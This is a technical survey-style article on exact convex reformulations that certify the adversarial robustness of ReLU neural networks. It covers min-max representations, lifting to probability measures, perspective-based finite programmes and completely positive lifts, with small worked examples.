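# When convex reformulations give exact robustness certificates in polynomial time

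## The certification problem and what an exact convex reformulation must achieve

Robustness certification means proving that a neural network's output stays acceptable for every input in a specified set. It is needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network gets them wrong. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) shows a photograph of a giant panda that an image classifier labels a goldfish after a small perturbation. Engineers can test a network by running attack algorithms against it, but a failed attack proves little because a stronger algorithm might succeed. A certificate proves that no attack using inputs from the set can succeed.

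Certifying a network means solving a nonconvex minimisation problem. Such a problem can have many local minima, so a search that settles in one may miss a lower one elsewhere. Several groups of researchers have therefore looked for a convex problem with the same answer. Showing that one exists is easier than determining when a computer can solve it in a reasonable time.

### Networks, attack sets and margins

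The networks considered here use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which a layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies ReLU (or nothing) to each entry. A network is a chain of such layers. The function it computes is continuous and piecewise affine, meaning that the input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, and on each region the output is a linear function plus a constant. In one of Bollig's examples, a network with three hidden units computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), which equals the larger of x₁ and x₂.

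The attack set X contains the inputs that an adversary may choose. It is usually a ball around a given input x̄ in a standard norm. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every x whose coordinates each lie within ε of those of x̄, so for an image, the adversary may change each pixel by at most ε. This ball is a box, which is a special case of a polytope, a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities.

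A classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest. Its margin g(x) against a rival class is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, treat each rival as a separate optimisation problem, so a classifier of ten digits gives nine problems per image. Each of them has the form that Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2023), in *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks*, call the certification problem:

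p* = inf { g(x) : x ∈ X }

Here "inf" is the infimum, the largest number that g never falls below on X. The model is certified on X if p* ≥ 0. Roth requires a strict inequality, which matters only when two classes tie. Sometimes a single margin is enough. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a vehicle's camera, where an adversary gains by making a pedestrian disappear from the classifier's output but has much less reason to make one appear, so only one direction of error needs a certificate.

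### Lower bounds and attacks

A lower bound or an attack can establish the sign of p*. A lower bound is a number L with g(x) ≥ L for all x in X, and it certifies the model if L ≥ 0. An attack is a point x in X with g(x) < 0, and it shows that the model is not robust. If the best available bound is negative and no one has found an attack, it is unknown whether the model is robust.

Most practical bounds come from a relaxation, an easier problem whose optimal value never exceeds p*. The difference between p* and that value is the relaxation gap. A relaxation with zero gap is exact, or tight, while a "tighter" one only has a smaller gap. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) calls a verifier sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe, and complete if it also never fails to declare a safe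 network safe. Relaxations give sound but incomplete verifiers. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes a complete verifier as one that must produce a violating input or prove that none exists. An exact method does this by returning p* together with a minimiser x*, which is the worst-case attack.

For general ReLU networks, the certification problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a box as the attack set, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the usual trade-off. A complete verifier uses branch and bound, a search through cases that takes exponential time in the worst case, while an incomplete verifier solves a polynomial-time relaxation but sometimes returns no answer. The relaxation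 often doesn't need to be exact. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) relies on the fact that a certificate requires only a nonnegative lower bound against every rival class, however far each bound lies below the true minimum.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs, two hidden units and the margin

g(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

on the box [−1, 1]². Each ReLU term is a convex function of x, and g subtracts both from a constant, so g is concave: between any two points its graph lies on or above the straight line that joins them. A concave function on a box reaches its minimum at a corner. To see why, hold one coordinate fixed and slide the other. A concave function of one variable is lowest at an end of its interval, so sliding to the better end never raises the value, and doing this for each coordinate in turn leads to a corner. (Soltanalian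 uses the mirror image of this argument, for the maximum of a convex function.)

That leaves four values to compute. At (1, 1) the ReLU terms are 2 and 0, and at (1, −1) they are 0 and 2, so g = 0.5 at both corners. At (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) both terms are zero and g = 2.5. Hence p* = 0.5 and the model is robust on this box. The two terms add up to 2 everywhere on the edge x₁ = 1, so every point on that edge attains the minimum and the worst-case attack is not unique.

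A crude relaxation misses this. Neither x₁ + x₂ nor x₁ − x₂ can exceed 2 on the box, so each ReLU term is at most 2, and g is at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. This bound is sound, but its relaxation gap of 2 is too large to certify robustness. A gap of at most 0.5 would have sufficed. The gap arises because the two terms reach 2 at different corners, but the relaxation allows both to reach 2 at once. The crude bound also underestimates the robust radius. On [−r, r]², the true minimum is 2.5 − 2r, which is nonnegative up to r = 1.25, while the crude bound is 2.5 − 4r, which is nonnegative only up to r = 0.625, half the true radius.

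Checking corners does not work in general. A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, and the margin of a trained network is rarely concave, so its minimum may lie in the interior.

### Convex, small and solvable

Convexity and polynomial size together do not guarantee that an algorithm can solve a problem in polynomial time, although descriptions of convex reformulations tend to conflate these three properties.

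An optimisation problem is convex if it minimises a convex function over a convex set. Convexity is useful because every local minimum is then a global one, as Davenport and Romberg (2026) explain in *Introduction to Convex Optimization*. An exact convex reformulation exists for minimising any continuous g over a closed and bounded X. It minimises t over the convex hull of all pairs (x, t) with x in X and t ≥ g(x), where the convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of these points. Its optimal value is exactly p*, but this construction doesn't provide a usable description of the hull, and finding one may be as hard as solving the original problem.

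Convexifying the problem can also lose the attack, even when it preserves the optimal value. Let g(x) = 1 − |x| on [−1, 1], where p* = 0 and the minimisers are −1 and 1. The convex hull of the graph of g contains the point (0, 0), halfway between the two minimisers, so a solver may correctly return the value 0 along with x = 0. But x = 0 is the safest input in the interval, since g reaches its maximum of 1 there. A reformulation meant to replace attack search as well as certification therefore needs a way to recover a true minimiser from its solution.

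Davenport and Romberg say that not all convex problems can be solved efficiently. Their example is a matrix norm, the largest value of ‖Av‖₁ over vectors v with entries between −1 and 1. Like every norm, it is convex as a function of A, but even evaluating it is NP-hard. The example bears on certification because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), so evaluating the norm amounts to finding the worst-case output of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network over a box.

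A small change in the definition of a convex set can make membership in it NP-hard to test. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v, and copositive if the inequality holds for every v with no negative entries. Both sets of matrices are convex cones. *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) notes that positive semidefiniteness can be tested in polynomial time, while testing copositivity is NP-hard.

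The size of a reformulation is a separate matter, and lifting can sometimes reduce it. Lifting rewrites a problem in a larger space of variables, where it becomes convex or has a shorter description. As Rothvoss (2013) recalls in *The matching polytope has exponential extension complexity*, the polytope of spanning trees in a complete graph with n nodes has exponentially many facets, yet it is a projection of a higher-dimensional polytope with only about n³ inequalities. Rothvoss then proves that every linear programme describing the polytope of perfect matchings (the ways of pairing off all the nodes), lifted or not, needs exponentially many inequalities. A problem can still be solvable in polynomial time without a short linear description, since an algorithm published by Edmonds in 1965 optimises any linear function over the perfect matching polytope in polynomial time.

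The converse also fails. A completely positive programme is a linear optimisation over matrices of the form BBᵀ, where B has no negative entries. Such a programme can be short to write down, and it lets researchers apply convex duality theory to hard problems, which *An Analytic Center Cutting Plane Method to Determine Complete Positivity* (2020) counts as an advantage. But even testing whether a single matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

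"Polynomial time" means polynomial in the length of the problem as written, which can vary enormously for the same function. It also usually refers to the time needed to find an approximate answer. For semidefinite programmes, which are linear optimisations over positive semidefinite matrices and the standard tractable example, *On the Turing model complexity of interior point methods for semidefinite programming* (2015) guarantees a solution to a fixed accuracy under some assumptions. "Exact" therefore means that the reformulation has no gap, not that the solver's answer has no numerical error. An error of 0.01 doesn't matter for the two-unit network above, where p* = 0.5, but it would leave the question unsettled if p* were exactly 0.

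### Duality and Slater points

Convex reformulations get their lower bounds from duality. Suppose the problem, called the primal, is to minimise f₀(x) subject to constraints fᵢ(x) ≤ 0, with all the functions convex. Give each constraint a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and define

d(λ) = inf over all x of [ f₀(x) + Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(x) ].

The dual problem is to maximise d(λ). At any feasible x the terms λᵢ fᵢ(x) are zero or negative, so d(λ) ≤ f₀(x). Every choice of multipliers therefore gives a lower bound on the primal optimum, which is called weak duality. Strong duality, which can fail even for convex problems, holds when the best such bound equals the primal optimum.

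In the two-unit network, the margin g is the smallest of four affine functions, one for each way the two hidden units can be on or off, because −ReLU(z) is the smaller of 0 and −z. The four functions are 2.5, 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ and 2.5 − 2x₁. For the last function and the constraint x₁ − 1 ≤ 0, d(λ) is the infimum of 2.5 − 2x₁ + λ(x₁ − 1), which is 0.5 when λ = 2 and −∞ otherwise. The multiplier 2 therefore proves that this function is at least 0.5 on the box. Multipliers of 1 on two sides of the box prove the same lower bound for each of the middle functions, and the constant needs no proof. Together these bounds give p* ≥ 0.5, and the point (1, 1) gives p* ≤ 0.5. With k hidden units, however, there can be as many as 2ᵏ on/off patterns to check.

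The usual guarantee of strong duality requires a Slater point. *Mathematical Foundations of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2021) defines this as a feasible point that satisfies every nonlinear inequality strictly and lies in the relative interior of the domain of each function involved. The relative interior of a set is its interior within the smallest flat space that contains it. For a line segment in the plane, this is the segment without its endpoints. Linear constraints may hold with equality. Whether a Slater point exists depends on which constraints describe the set. The set {0} has a Slater point when described by x = 0 but not when described by x² ≤ 0, because no real number has a negative square.

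A problem attains its optimum if some feasible point reaches the optimal value. For example, the infimum of e⁻ˣ over the real numbers is 0, but no x gives 0. A ReLU network always has a worst-case input on a closed and bounded attack set, but a lifted problem or its dual may still have no optimal solution from which to recover the attack. Zhen and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for a version of the dual written with other variables. If either problem has a Slater point, the optimal values agree and the other problem attains its optimum. If the feasible set of either problem is nonempty and bounded, the values agree and that same problem attains its optimum.

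### Four positions

Researchers disagree about how far exactness and polynomial time can go together. Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi lift the problem to probability measures and compute p* exactly for min-max functions, which have the form g(x) = minᵢ maxⱼ (aᵢⱼ·x + bᵢⱼ). Brown and colleagues lift it to completely positive matrices, and the resulting convex problem is exact for ReLU networks in general but NP-hard. Raghunathan and colleagues opened a third line of work in 2018, in which researchers use semidefinite relaxations that may have a gap and study when the gap vanishes, as it does when the solution matrix has rank one. Defenders of branch and bound reply that even the best layer-by-layer convex relaxation leaves a gap, as Salman and colleagues showed in 2019, and that exactness on general networks requires splitting into cases. The four groups disagree about what the regularity conditions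 contribute (boundedness, Slater points and nonredundancy, which means that each affine part of a convex piece attains the maximum somewhere), where the computational hardness lies once a reformulation is exact, and whether the models that allow exact certificates are good enough to use.

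## The case for lifting to probability measures: exact certificates for min-max models

Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi compute p* exactly by rewriting the margin. Their models are the min-max functions introduced above, in which g(x) is the smallest of m convex pieces gᵢ(x) = maxⱼ (aᵢⱼ·x + bᵢⱼ), each with n affine parts. The outer minimum makes g nonconvex. The two-unit network above has this form, with four convex pieces of one affine part each.

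### Every ReLU network has a min-max form

In principle, every ReLU network has this min-max form, because it computes a continuous piecewise affine function. Ovchinnikov (2018), in *Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions*, proved that any such function f on a closed convex domain is a maximum of minima of its affine components. Applying the theorem to −f and changing signs gives a minimum of maxima.

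The proof is constructive. Let f have the distinct affine components f₁, …, f_N. The hyperplanes on which two components agree cut the domain into regions, and the order of the components is fixed within each region. For each region P, let G_P be the maximum of the components that lie at or below f on P. One of these components equals f on P, so G_P = f on P. If every G_P also lies at or above f on all other regions, then f is the minimum of the functions G_P, which is a min-max form.

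For any two regions P and Q, the proof needs a component that is at or below f on P and at or above f on Q. Ovchinnikov finds one by induction on the number of hyperplanes that separate P from Q. A simpler argument uses the straight segment from a point p in P to a point q in Q. Subtract from f the affine function that joins its values at p and q, so that the difference is zero at both ends. If the difference starts by rising or staying level, the component at p works, because it equals f at p and its extension is at or above f at q. If the difference starts by falling, it must later climb back to zero, and the component on which it reaches zero is below f at p and at or above f at q. This argument requires the segment to stay inside the domain, which convexity guarantees. Ovchinnikov gives a nonconvex union of three triangles on which the theorem fails.

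The theorem guarantees that a min-max form exists but not that it is small. Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi avoid the conversion in their experiments by training min-max models directly. Since ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set, min-max functions can too.

### From points to probability measures

Suppose the adversary chooses a probability measure μ on X instead of a point x in X, and receives the expected margin. The adversary can still choose a single point x by using the Dirac measure δₓ, which puts all its mass at x and has expected margin g(x). The certification problem is therefore the same as minimising the expected margin over Dirac measures.

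In this version the objective is linear in μ, however irregular g may be. The nonconvexity has moved into the feasible set, because an even mixture of two different Dirac measures is not a Dirac measure. Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi remove it by admitting every probability measure:

p′ = inf { E_μ[g(x)] : μ is a probability measure on X }.

Lifting to probability measures enlarges the feasible set without opening the relaxation gap that such an enlargement usually creates. The larger set includes the Dirac measures, so p′ ≤ p*. Since g(x) ≥ p* at every point of X, the average of g under any probability measure on X is also at least p*, so p′ ≥ p*. Hence p′ = p*, which is their first proposition.

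Their second proposition shows how to recover a worst-case attack from an optimal measure. Suppose the measure is discrete, with weights λᵢ at points vᵢ, called atoms. Then the sum of λᵢ(g(vᵢ) − p*) is zero. No term is negative, so every term is zero, and g(vᵢ) = p* wherever λᵢ > 0. Every atom with positive weight is therefore a worst-case attack.

Neither proof uses the min-max form, or even the convexity of X. The lift is as general as taking the convex hull of the graph of g. It is also just as unusable at this stage, because a probability measure on X has infinitely many degrees of freedom.

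### Reducing the measure to m atoms

For a min-max function and a convex attack set, m atoms are enough. Take any measure μ and assign each point of X to a convex piece that is smallest there. Let λᵢ be the mass assigned to piece i and let vᵢ be the mean position of that mass, which lies in X because X is closed and convex. A convex function at the mean is at most its average (Jensen's inequality), so moving all the mass of piece i to vᵢ cannot raise the average of gᵢ. The problem becomes

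minimise λ₁g₁(v₁) + … + λ_m g_m(v_m)

over points vᵢ in X and nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

This problem is finite but not yet convex, because it multiplies unknowns together, and even the simple product λv is saddle-shaped. Substituting xᵢ = λᵢvᵢ turns each term into λᵢgᵢ(xᵢ/λᵢ), which is convex in xᵢ and λᵢ jointly. Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2021) use the same substitution for a much wider class of problems in *A Unified Theory of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a revised version of the work cited above for Slater points. Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi take their finite programme from that paper.

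The perspective of a function f is P_f(x, t) = t·f(x/t) for t > 0. For example, the perspective of x² is x²/t. The formula is undefined at t = 0, so a limit has to replace it there. *Convex Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs Derived from Generalized Disjunctive Programming using Cones* (2021) describes the trouble this causes in nonlinear solvers, which often substitute an approximation. The functions needed for certification have perspectives that are well defined at t = 0 without any modification.

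The dual programme also needs the conjugate,

f*(y) = supₓ [ y·x − f(x) ].

Rearranging the definition gives f(x) ≥ y·x − f*(y) for every x, and f*(y) is the smallest constant for which this holds. So y·x − f*(y) is the highest affine function of slope y that never exceeds f, and f*(y) is infinite if no such function exists. For f(x) = |x|, f*(y) is 0 when |y| ≤ 1 and infinite otherwise. The table below covers the margin and the two usual kinds of attack set. In it, ‖y‖∗ is the dual norm of y, the largest value of y·x over all x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

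| Function f(x) | Perspective P_f(x, t) | Conjugate f*(y) |
|---|---|---|
| maxⱼ (aⱼ·x + bⱼ) | maxⱼ (aⱼ·x + bⱼt) | least value of −Σⱼθⱼbⱼ over weights θ ≥ 0 with Σⱼθⱼ = 1 and Σⱼθⱼaⱼ = y |
| ‖x − x̄‖ − ε (norm ball) | ‖x − t·x̄‖ − εt | y·x̄ + ε if ‖y‖∗ ≤ 1, otherwise ∞ |
| ψ·x + ω (one side of a polytope) | ψ·x + ωt | −ω if y = ψ, otherwise ∞ |

### The finite programme and its dual

Let X be the set of points with cₖ(x) ≤ 0 for every k, where each cₖ is convex. The finite programme has a number λᵢ, a number ηᵢ and a vector xᵢ for each convex piece:

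minimise η₁ + … + η_m

subject to P_gᵢ(xᵢ, λᵢ) ≤ ηᵢ and P_cₖ(xᵢ, λᵢ) ≤ 0 for all i and k, with λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_m = 1.

For a norm ball, the table turns the constraints on piece i into

aᵢⱼ·xᵢ + bᵢⱼλᵢ ≤ ηᵢ for all j, and ‖xᵢ − λᵢx̄‖ ≤ ελᵢ.

For a polytope, the constraints ψₖ·xᵢ + ωₖλᵢ ≤ 0 for all k replace the norm constraint. Each convex piece has its own copy of the input, scaled by the piece's weight, and this copy must lie in the attack set scaled by the same weight. In d dimensions, the programme has m(d + 2) variables. It is a linear programme when X is a polytope or an ℓ∞ ball. When X is an ℓ2 ball, it is a second-order cone programme, another standard type that solvers handle well.

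The dual, in general form, is

maximise −α

subject to gᵢ*(yᵢ) + Σₖ P_cₖ*(zᵢₖ, βᵢₖ) ≤ α and yᵢ + Σₖ zᵢₖ = 0 for all i, with βᵢₖ ≥ 0.

It becomes easier to read with s = −α. For a norm ball, eliminating z and β leaves the problem of maximising s subject to

s ≤ yᵢ·x̄ − ε‖yᵢ‖∗ − gᵢ*(yᵢ) for every i.

The affine function yᵢ·x − gᵢ*(yᵢ) lies under gᵢ, and the right-hand side is its minimum over the ball. A dual solution is therefore a set of m affine functions, one under each convex piece, that are all at least s on the attack set. Anyone can check this certificate without repeating the optimisation.

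Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi point out that a closed formula for gᵢ* would require listing the vertices of a polyhedron, which is NP-hard in general. Linear programming duality makes the list unnecessary, because a weighted average of the affine parts of gᵢ always lies under gᵢ. With weights θᵢⱼ ≥ 0 that sum to 1 for each i, the ball constraint becomes

s ≤ Σⱼ θᵢⱼ(aᵢⱼ·x̄ + bᵢⱼ) − ε‖Σⱼ θᵢⱼaᵢⱼ‖∗,

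and for a polytope the corresponding conditions are

s ≤ Σⱼ θᵢⱼbᵢⱼ + Σₖ βᵢₖωₖ and Σⱼ θᵢⱼaᵢⱼ + Σₖ βᵢₖψₖ = 0.

They arrive at an equivalent but longer condition, with a separate linear programme for each affine part.

Their results assume that the attack set is bounded, that one of the two finite programmes has a Slater point (the dual, in the theorem they cite from Zhen and colleagues), and that the convex pieces are nonredundant, which they use to rewrite the conjugate. The theorem then states that the finite programme, its dual and the problem over measures all have the same value. For any solution of the finite programme, the measure with weight λᵢ at the point xᵢ/λᵢ, for each i with λᵢ > 0, is optimal. Together with the two propositions, this implies that the common value is p* and that each of these points is a worst-case attack.

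### The programme on two small models

In the two-unit network the attack set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin, so each coordinate of xᵢ lies between −λᵢ and λᵢ. The four affine pieces found earlier have minima 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 over this ball, so the smallest possible values of the ηᵢ are 2.5λ₁, 0.5λ₂, 0.5λ₃ and 0.5λ₄. Since the weights λᵢ sum to 1, the objective is then 0.5 + 2λ₁. Its minimum is 0.5, reached at λ₁ = 0, and this equals p*.

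In the dual, the four slopes are (0, 0), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−2, 0), with ℓ1 norms 0, 2, 2 and 2. Subtracting each norm from 2.5 gives the same four numbers, and the largest s that exceeds none of them is 0.5.

The solution is not unique. One optimal choice is λ₂ = λ₃ = 1/2, with atoms at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their average, (1, 0), is also a worst-case attack, but only because the whole edge between the corners happens to attain the minimum in this example.

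Take instead g(x) = min(|x + 1|, |x − 1|) on [−2, 2]. Its convex pieces have two affine parts each, since |x + 1| is the larger of x + 1 and −x − 1. The minimum is 0, at −1 and at 1. Here the programme minimises η₁ + η₂ subject to

|x₁ + λ₁| ≤ η₁, |x₂ − λ₂| ≤ η₂, |x₁| ≤ 2λ₁, |x₂| ≤ 2λ₂ and λ₁ + λ₂ = 1,

with x₁ and x₂ standing for the two scaled copies of the single input. The value 0 is attainable for any weights, with x₁ = −λ₁ and x₂ = λ₂. Dividing by the weights gives the atoms −1 and 1, both genuine attacks. But the mean of the measure is x₁ + x₂ = λ₂ − λ₁, which is 0 when the weights are equal, and g(0) = 1 is the highest value that g takes on the interval. Equal weights are also a likely output, since interior-point solvers tend towards the middle of the set of optimal solutions.

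Keeping the copies apart thus preserves the attack. Minimising the convex envelope of g (the largest convex function that never exceeds g) can instead lose it, as with 1 − |x| above. Anderson's (2024) dissertation, *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation*, which contains a later version of the same results, also considers the envelope. The envelope agrees with the finite programme on the relative interior of the feasible set, but Anderson finds it difficult to obtain regularity conditions that cover the rest.

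If numerical error leaves a solver with a feasible solution whose total is within δ of p*, the weighted average of the excesses g(vᵢ) − p* is at most δ, so at least one atom is within δ of the worst case. An atom of weight λᵢ is only guaranteed to be within δ/λᵢ, a bound too loose to be useful when λᵢ is nearly zero. It is therefore safest to evaluate g at every atom and keep the one with the lowest value.

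### Solving m separate programmes instead

The minimum of a minimum does not depend on the order in which one takes the two minima, so

p* = minᵢ min { gᵢ(x) : x ∈ X }.

Each inner problem is already convex. When X is a polytope, each is a linear programme in d + 1 variables that minimises t subject to x ∈ X and aᵢⱼ·x + bᵢⱼ ≤ t for all j. Solve it once for each i, and the smallest optimal value is p*, with the corresponding x as a worst-case attack. This requires no measures, perspectives or Slater points.

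Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi come close to this method but dismiss it. They write p* as a minimum over x, t and the index i, and remark that the integer variable i makes this formulation inefficient to solve in general. Anderson repeats the remark in the dissertation. Having many integer variables can make a problem slow to solve, since k binary variables have 2ᵏ joint settings. But this formulation has only one integer variable, with m possible values, so trying them all takes m solves.

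The finite programme contains these m problems. Once the weights are fixed, the convex pieces are independent, and the best total is λ₁p₁ + … + λ_m p_m, where pᵢ is the minimum of gᵢ over X. Optimising over the weights then means finding the smallest pᵢ. Solving the problems jointly can be slower. If a solver's running time grows with the cube of the number of variables, the joint programme takes about m² times as long as the m separate ones combined, although a solver that exploits the block structure avoids most of this slowdown. Separate programmes can also run in parallel, and the search can stop as soon as one produces an attack.

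This method predates the 2023 paper. *Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) uses it to verify "two-level lattice" networks, which compute a maximum of M minima of affine functions. To check that the output never exceeds a threshold b on a polytope, the tool tests for each minimum whether all its affine functions can exceed b at the same point. Each test is a linear feasibility problem, plus some linear programmes to handle the strict inequality. Changing the sign of the output turns this into the certification problem for a min-max function. On networks built in this form, the tool was more than 400 times faster than the fastest general-purpose verifier tested. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) had already given an algorithm for more general output constraints, which runs in polynomial time when the input dimension is fixed.

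Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi's claim to be first is therefore hard to defend. Anderson still describes the work as the first, to the author's knowledge, to use min-max representations for robustness certification. The work's results do cover curved attack sets such as ℓ2 balls, which *Fast BATLLNN* does not treat, but solving one convex programme per piece also works for those sets.

Both methods are efficient in only one direction, since the minimum of a min-max function over X is easy to compute but the maximum is not. Ferlez and colleagues face the reverse problem when they check that a lattice network never falls below a threshold. A violation requires all M minima to fall below the threshold, and each minimum does so if any of its affine functions does. With two affine functions per minimum, that makes 2ᴹ combinations. They instead enumerate the regions into which N hyperplanes divide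 the input space, which number on the order of Nᵈ/d! for N affine functions in a fixed dimension d. The easy direction is enough for a classifier that needs protection against one kind of error, but a controller whose output must stay between two limits needs both.

For norm balls, another bound takes even less computation because it requires no optimisation. Anderson proves that the Lipschitz constant of a min-max function (its greatest rate of change) is exactly the largest ‖aᵢⱼ‖∗ if every affine part coincides with g on some open set. It follows that p* ≥ g(x̄) − ε·max ‖aᵢⱼ‖∗. For the two-unit network, this gives 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which is exact. For min(|x + 1|, |x − 1|) on [−2, 2], it gives 1 − 2 = −1, but p* = 0. Anderson notes that such bounds are generally loose.

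### Unions of convex sets

The finite programme also has a longer history outside machine learning. The pairs (x, t) with x in X and t ≥ g(x) form a union of m convex sets, one for each convex piece. Disjunctive programming, which Egon Balas began in the early 1970s, studies optimisation over such unions. *Pseudo basic steps* (Papageorgiou and Trespalacios, 2025) recounts that Ceria and Soares used perspective functions to describe the convex hull of a finite union of convex sets, and that the standard formulation gives each set its own copy of the variables. Minimising a linear function over the union gives the same value as minimising it over the closed convex hull. This explains, without reference to probability, why the finite programme is exact.

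It also explains why a single outer minimum matters. When a problem involves several unions, replacing each with its convex hull generally leaves a gap. Merging the unions into one closes the gap, but the number of sets may grow exponentially. For example, *Minimizing a Sum of Clipped Convex Functions* (2019) and *Global and local approaches for the minimization of a sum* (2025) both formulate sums of minima with perspectives and 0/1 variables, and allowing those variables to take fractional values gives only a lower bound.

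Adding the convex term |x| to the one-dimensional example shows the difference. On [−2, 2], the minimum of |x| + min(|x + 1|, |x − 1|) is 1. Replacing the second term with its convex envelope, which is 0 on [−1, 1], gives a lower bound of 0. Moving |x| inside the minimum produces two convex pieces, |x| + |x + 1| and |x| + |x − 1|, and the finite programme then returns 1. Writing a network in min-max form does this merging in advance.

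### Moment constraints and distributional attacks

The measure formulation's one advantage over separate programmes is that it can accommodate constraints on the measure as a whole. Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi remark that adding moment constraints, which bound the expected value of some function of x, could model "distributional attacks", but they do not test the idea. The theory of Zhen and colleagues already includes such constraints. When h is convex, the constraint E_μ[h(x)] ≤ ρ adds the inequality Σᵢ P_h(xᵢ, λᵢ) ≤ ρ to the finite programme, where P_h is the perspective of h. This inequality links the convex pieces, so solving each piece separately no longer gives the answer.

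Suppose an adversary attacks many inputs with a limited total budget. Let x between 0 and 1 be the strength of an attack, and let the margin be min(1, 3 − 4x), which stays at 1 up to x = 1/2 and then falls to −1 at x = 1. The average strength may not exceed 1/2. If every attack has strength 1/2 or less, the average margin is 1. If the adversary attacks half of the inputs at full strength and leaves the rest alone, the average margin drops to 0. The finite programme with the extra constraint finds this strategy, with weight 1/2 on each of the atoms 0 and 1.

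The example also shows that a distributional certificate gives a weaker guarantee. An average margin of 0 passes the test of being at least zero, even though half of the inputs have a margin of −1. With a moment constraint, the atoms of an optimal measure are no longer all worst-case attacks, since the atom at 0 has margin 1. The extension is useful for bounding an average loss under a budget, but it does not certify the model on X.

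Even here, separate programmes still work if one replaces the budget constraint with a penalty of weight β ≥ 0. For a given β, one minimises gᵢ(x) + β(h(x) − ρ) over X for each convex piece, and the smallest minimum is a lower bound on the average margin. Under strong duality, the best β makes this bound exact. In the example, the two pieces give 1 − β/2 and −1 + β/2 for β up to 4, and the smaller of the two is largest at β = 2, where both are 0. With a single moment constraint, this is a search over one number, with m convex programmes to solve at each step. Each additional constraint adds a dimension to the search, and the joint programme then becomes more convenient.

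## The case for exact cones: completely positive programmes and their doubly nonnegative relaxation

The min-max form of an existing ReLU network may have far too many convex pieces to write down. Brown and colleagues avoid converting to that form by describing the network unit by unit and lifting this description to a matrix. Their exact reformulation grows only polynomially with the number of units, but it remains NP-hard to solve. In practice one therefore solves a semidefinite relaxation, which has usually had no gap on the small random networks tested so far.

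### Splitting each unit into two parts

Brown and colleagues split the value z of each unit before ReLU into z = z⁺ − z⁻, where z⁺ ≥ 0, z⁻ ≥ 0 and z⁺z⁻ = 0. At least one part must be zero, so z⁺ = ReLU(z) and z⁻ = ReLU(−z). They split the inputs and outputs the same way. Linear equations then connect the layers, with each layer's z⁺ − z⁻ equal to a weight matrix times the previous layer's z⁺, plus a bias. The first layer uses the full input z⁺ − z⁻ instead of z⁺. They also turn each inequality that defines the attack set into an equation by adding a nonnegative slack variable equal to the gap between the inequality's two sides.

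We collect these parts and slack variables in one vector y. The certification problem is then to minimise a linear function q·y over y ≥ 0, subject to linear equations v·y = c and one product constraint z⁺z⁻ = 0 per unit. Only the product constraints are nonconvex.

The lift adds a matrix U, whose entry Uᵢⱼ stands for the product yᵢyⱼ. Let M be the larger matrix with U in its upper left block, y in its last column and last row, and 1 in the corner. The completely positive programme is:

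minimise q·y

subject to v·y = c and vᵀUv = c² for every linear equation,

U[z⁺, z⁻] = 0 for every unit, and M completely positive.

Here U[z⁺, z⁻] is the entry of U that stands for the product of the two parts. Every constraint except the last is linear in y and U. With N units and r input inequalities, M has 2N + r + 1 rows. For a network with two inputs, ten hidden units and one output, whose inputs range over a box, M is 31 × 31.

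### Why every factor is a run of the network

Any actual run of the network gives a feasible M, namely the product of the column (y, 1) with its own transpose. The optimal value is therefore at most p*. The other direction needs the nonnegative factors. A completely positive M is a sum of terms (u_k, ξ_k)(u_k, ξ_k)ᵀ, where the vectors u_k and the numbers ξ_k have no negative entries. Comparing blocks gives

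Σ_k ξ_k² = 1, y = Σ_k ξ_k u_k and U = Σ_k u_k u_kᵀ.

Each linear equation appears twice, once as it stands and once squared. Together, the two versions force every factor to satisfy the equation:

Σ_k (v·u_k − cξ_k)² = vᵀUv − 2c(v·y) + c² = c² − 2c² + c² = 0.

A sum of squares is zero only if each square is zero, so v·u_k = cξ_k for every k. (Brown and colleagues reach the same conclusion using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.) The unsquared equation alone would fix only an average over the factors.

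Each product constraint sets an entry U[z⁺, z⁻] to zero. This entry is the sum over k of the products of the z⁺ and z⁻ entries of u_k. None of these products is negative, so each of them is zero. Whenever ξ_k > 0, the vector u_k/ξ_k is therefore nonnegative, satisfies every linear equation and has a zero part in every unit, so it is a valid run of the network on an input in X.

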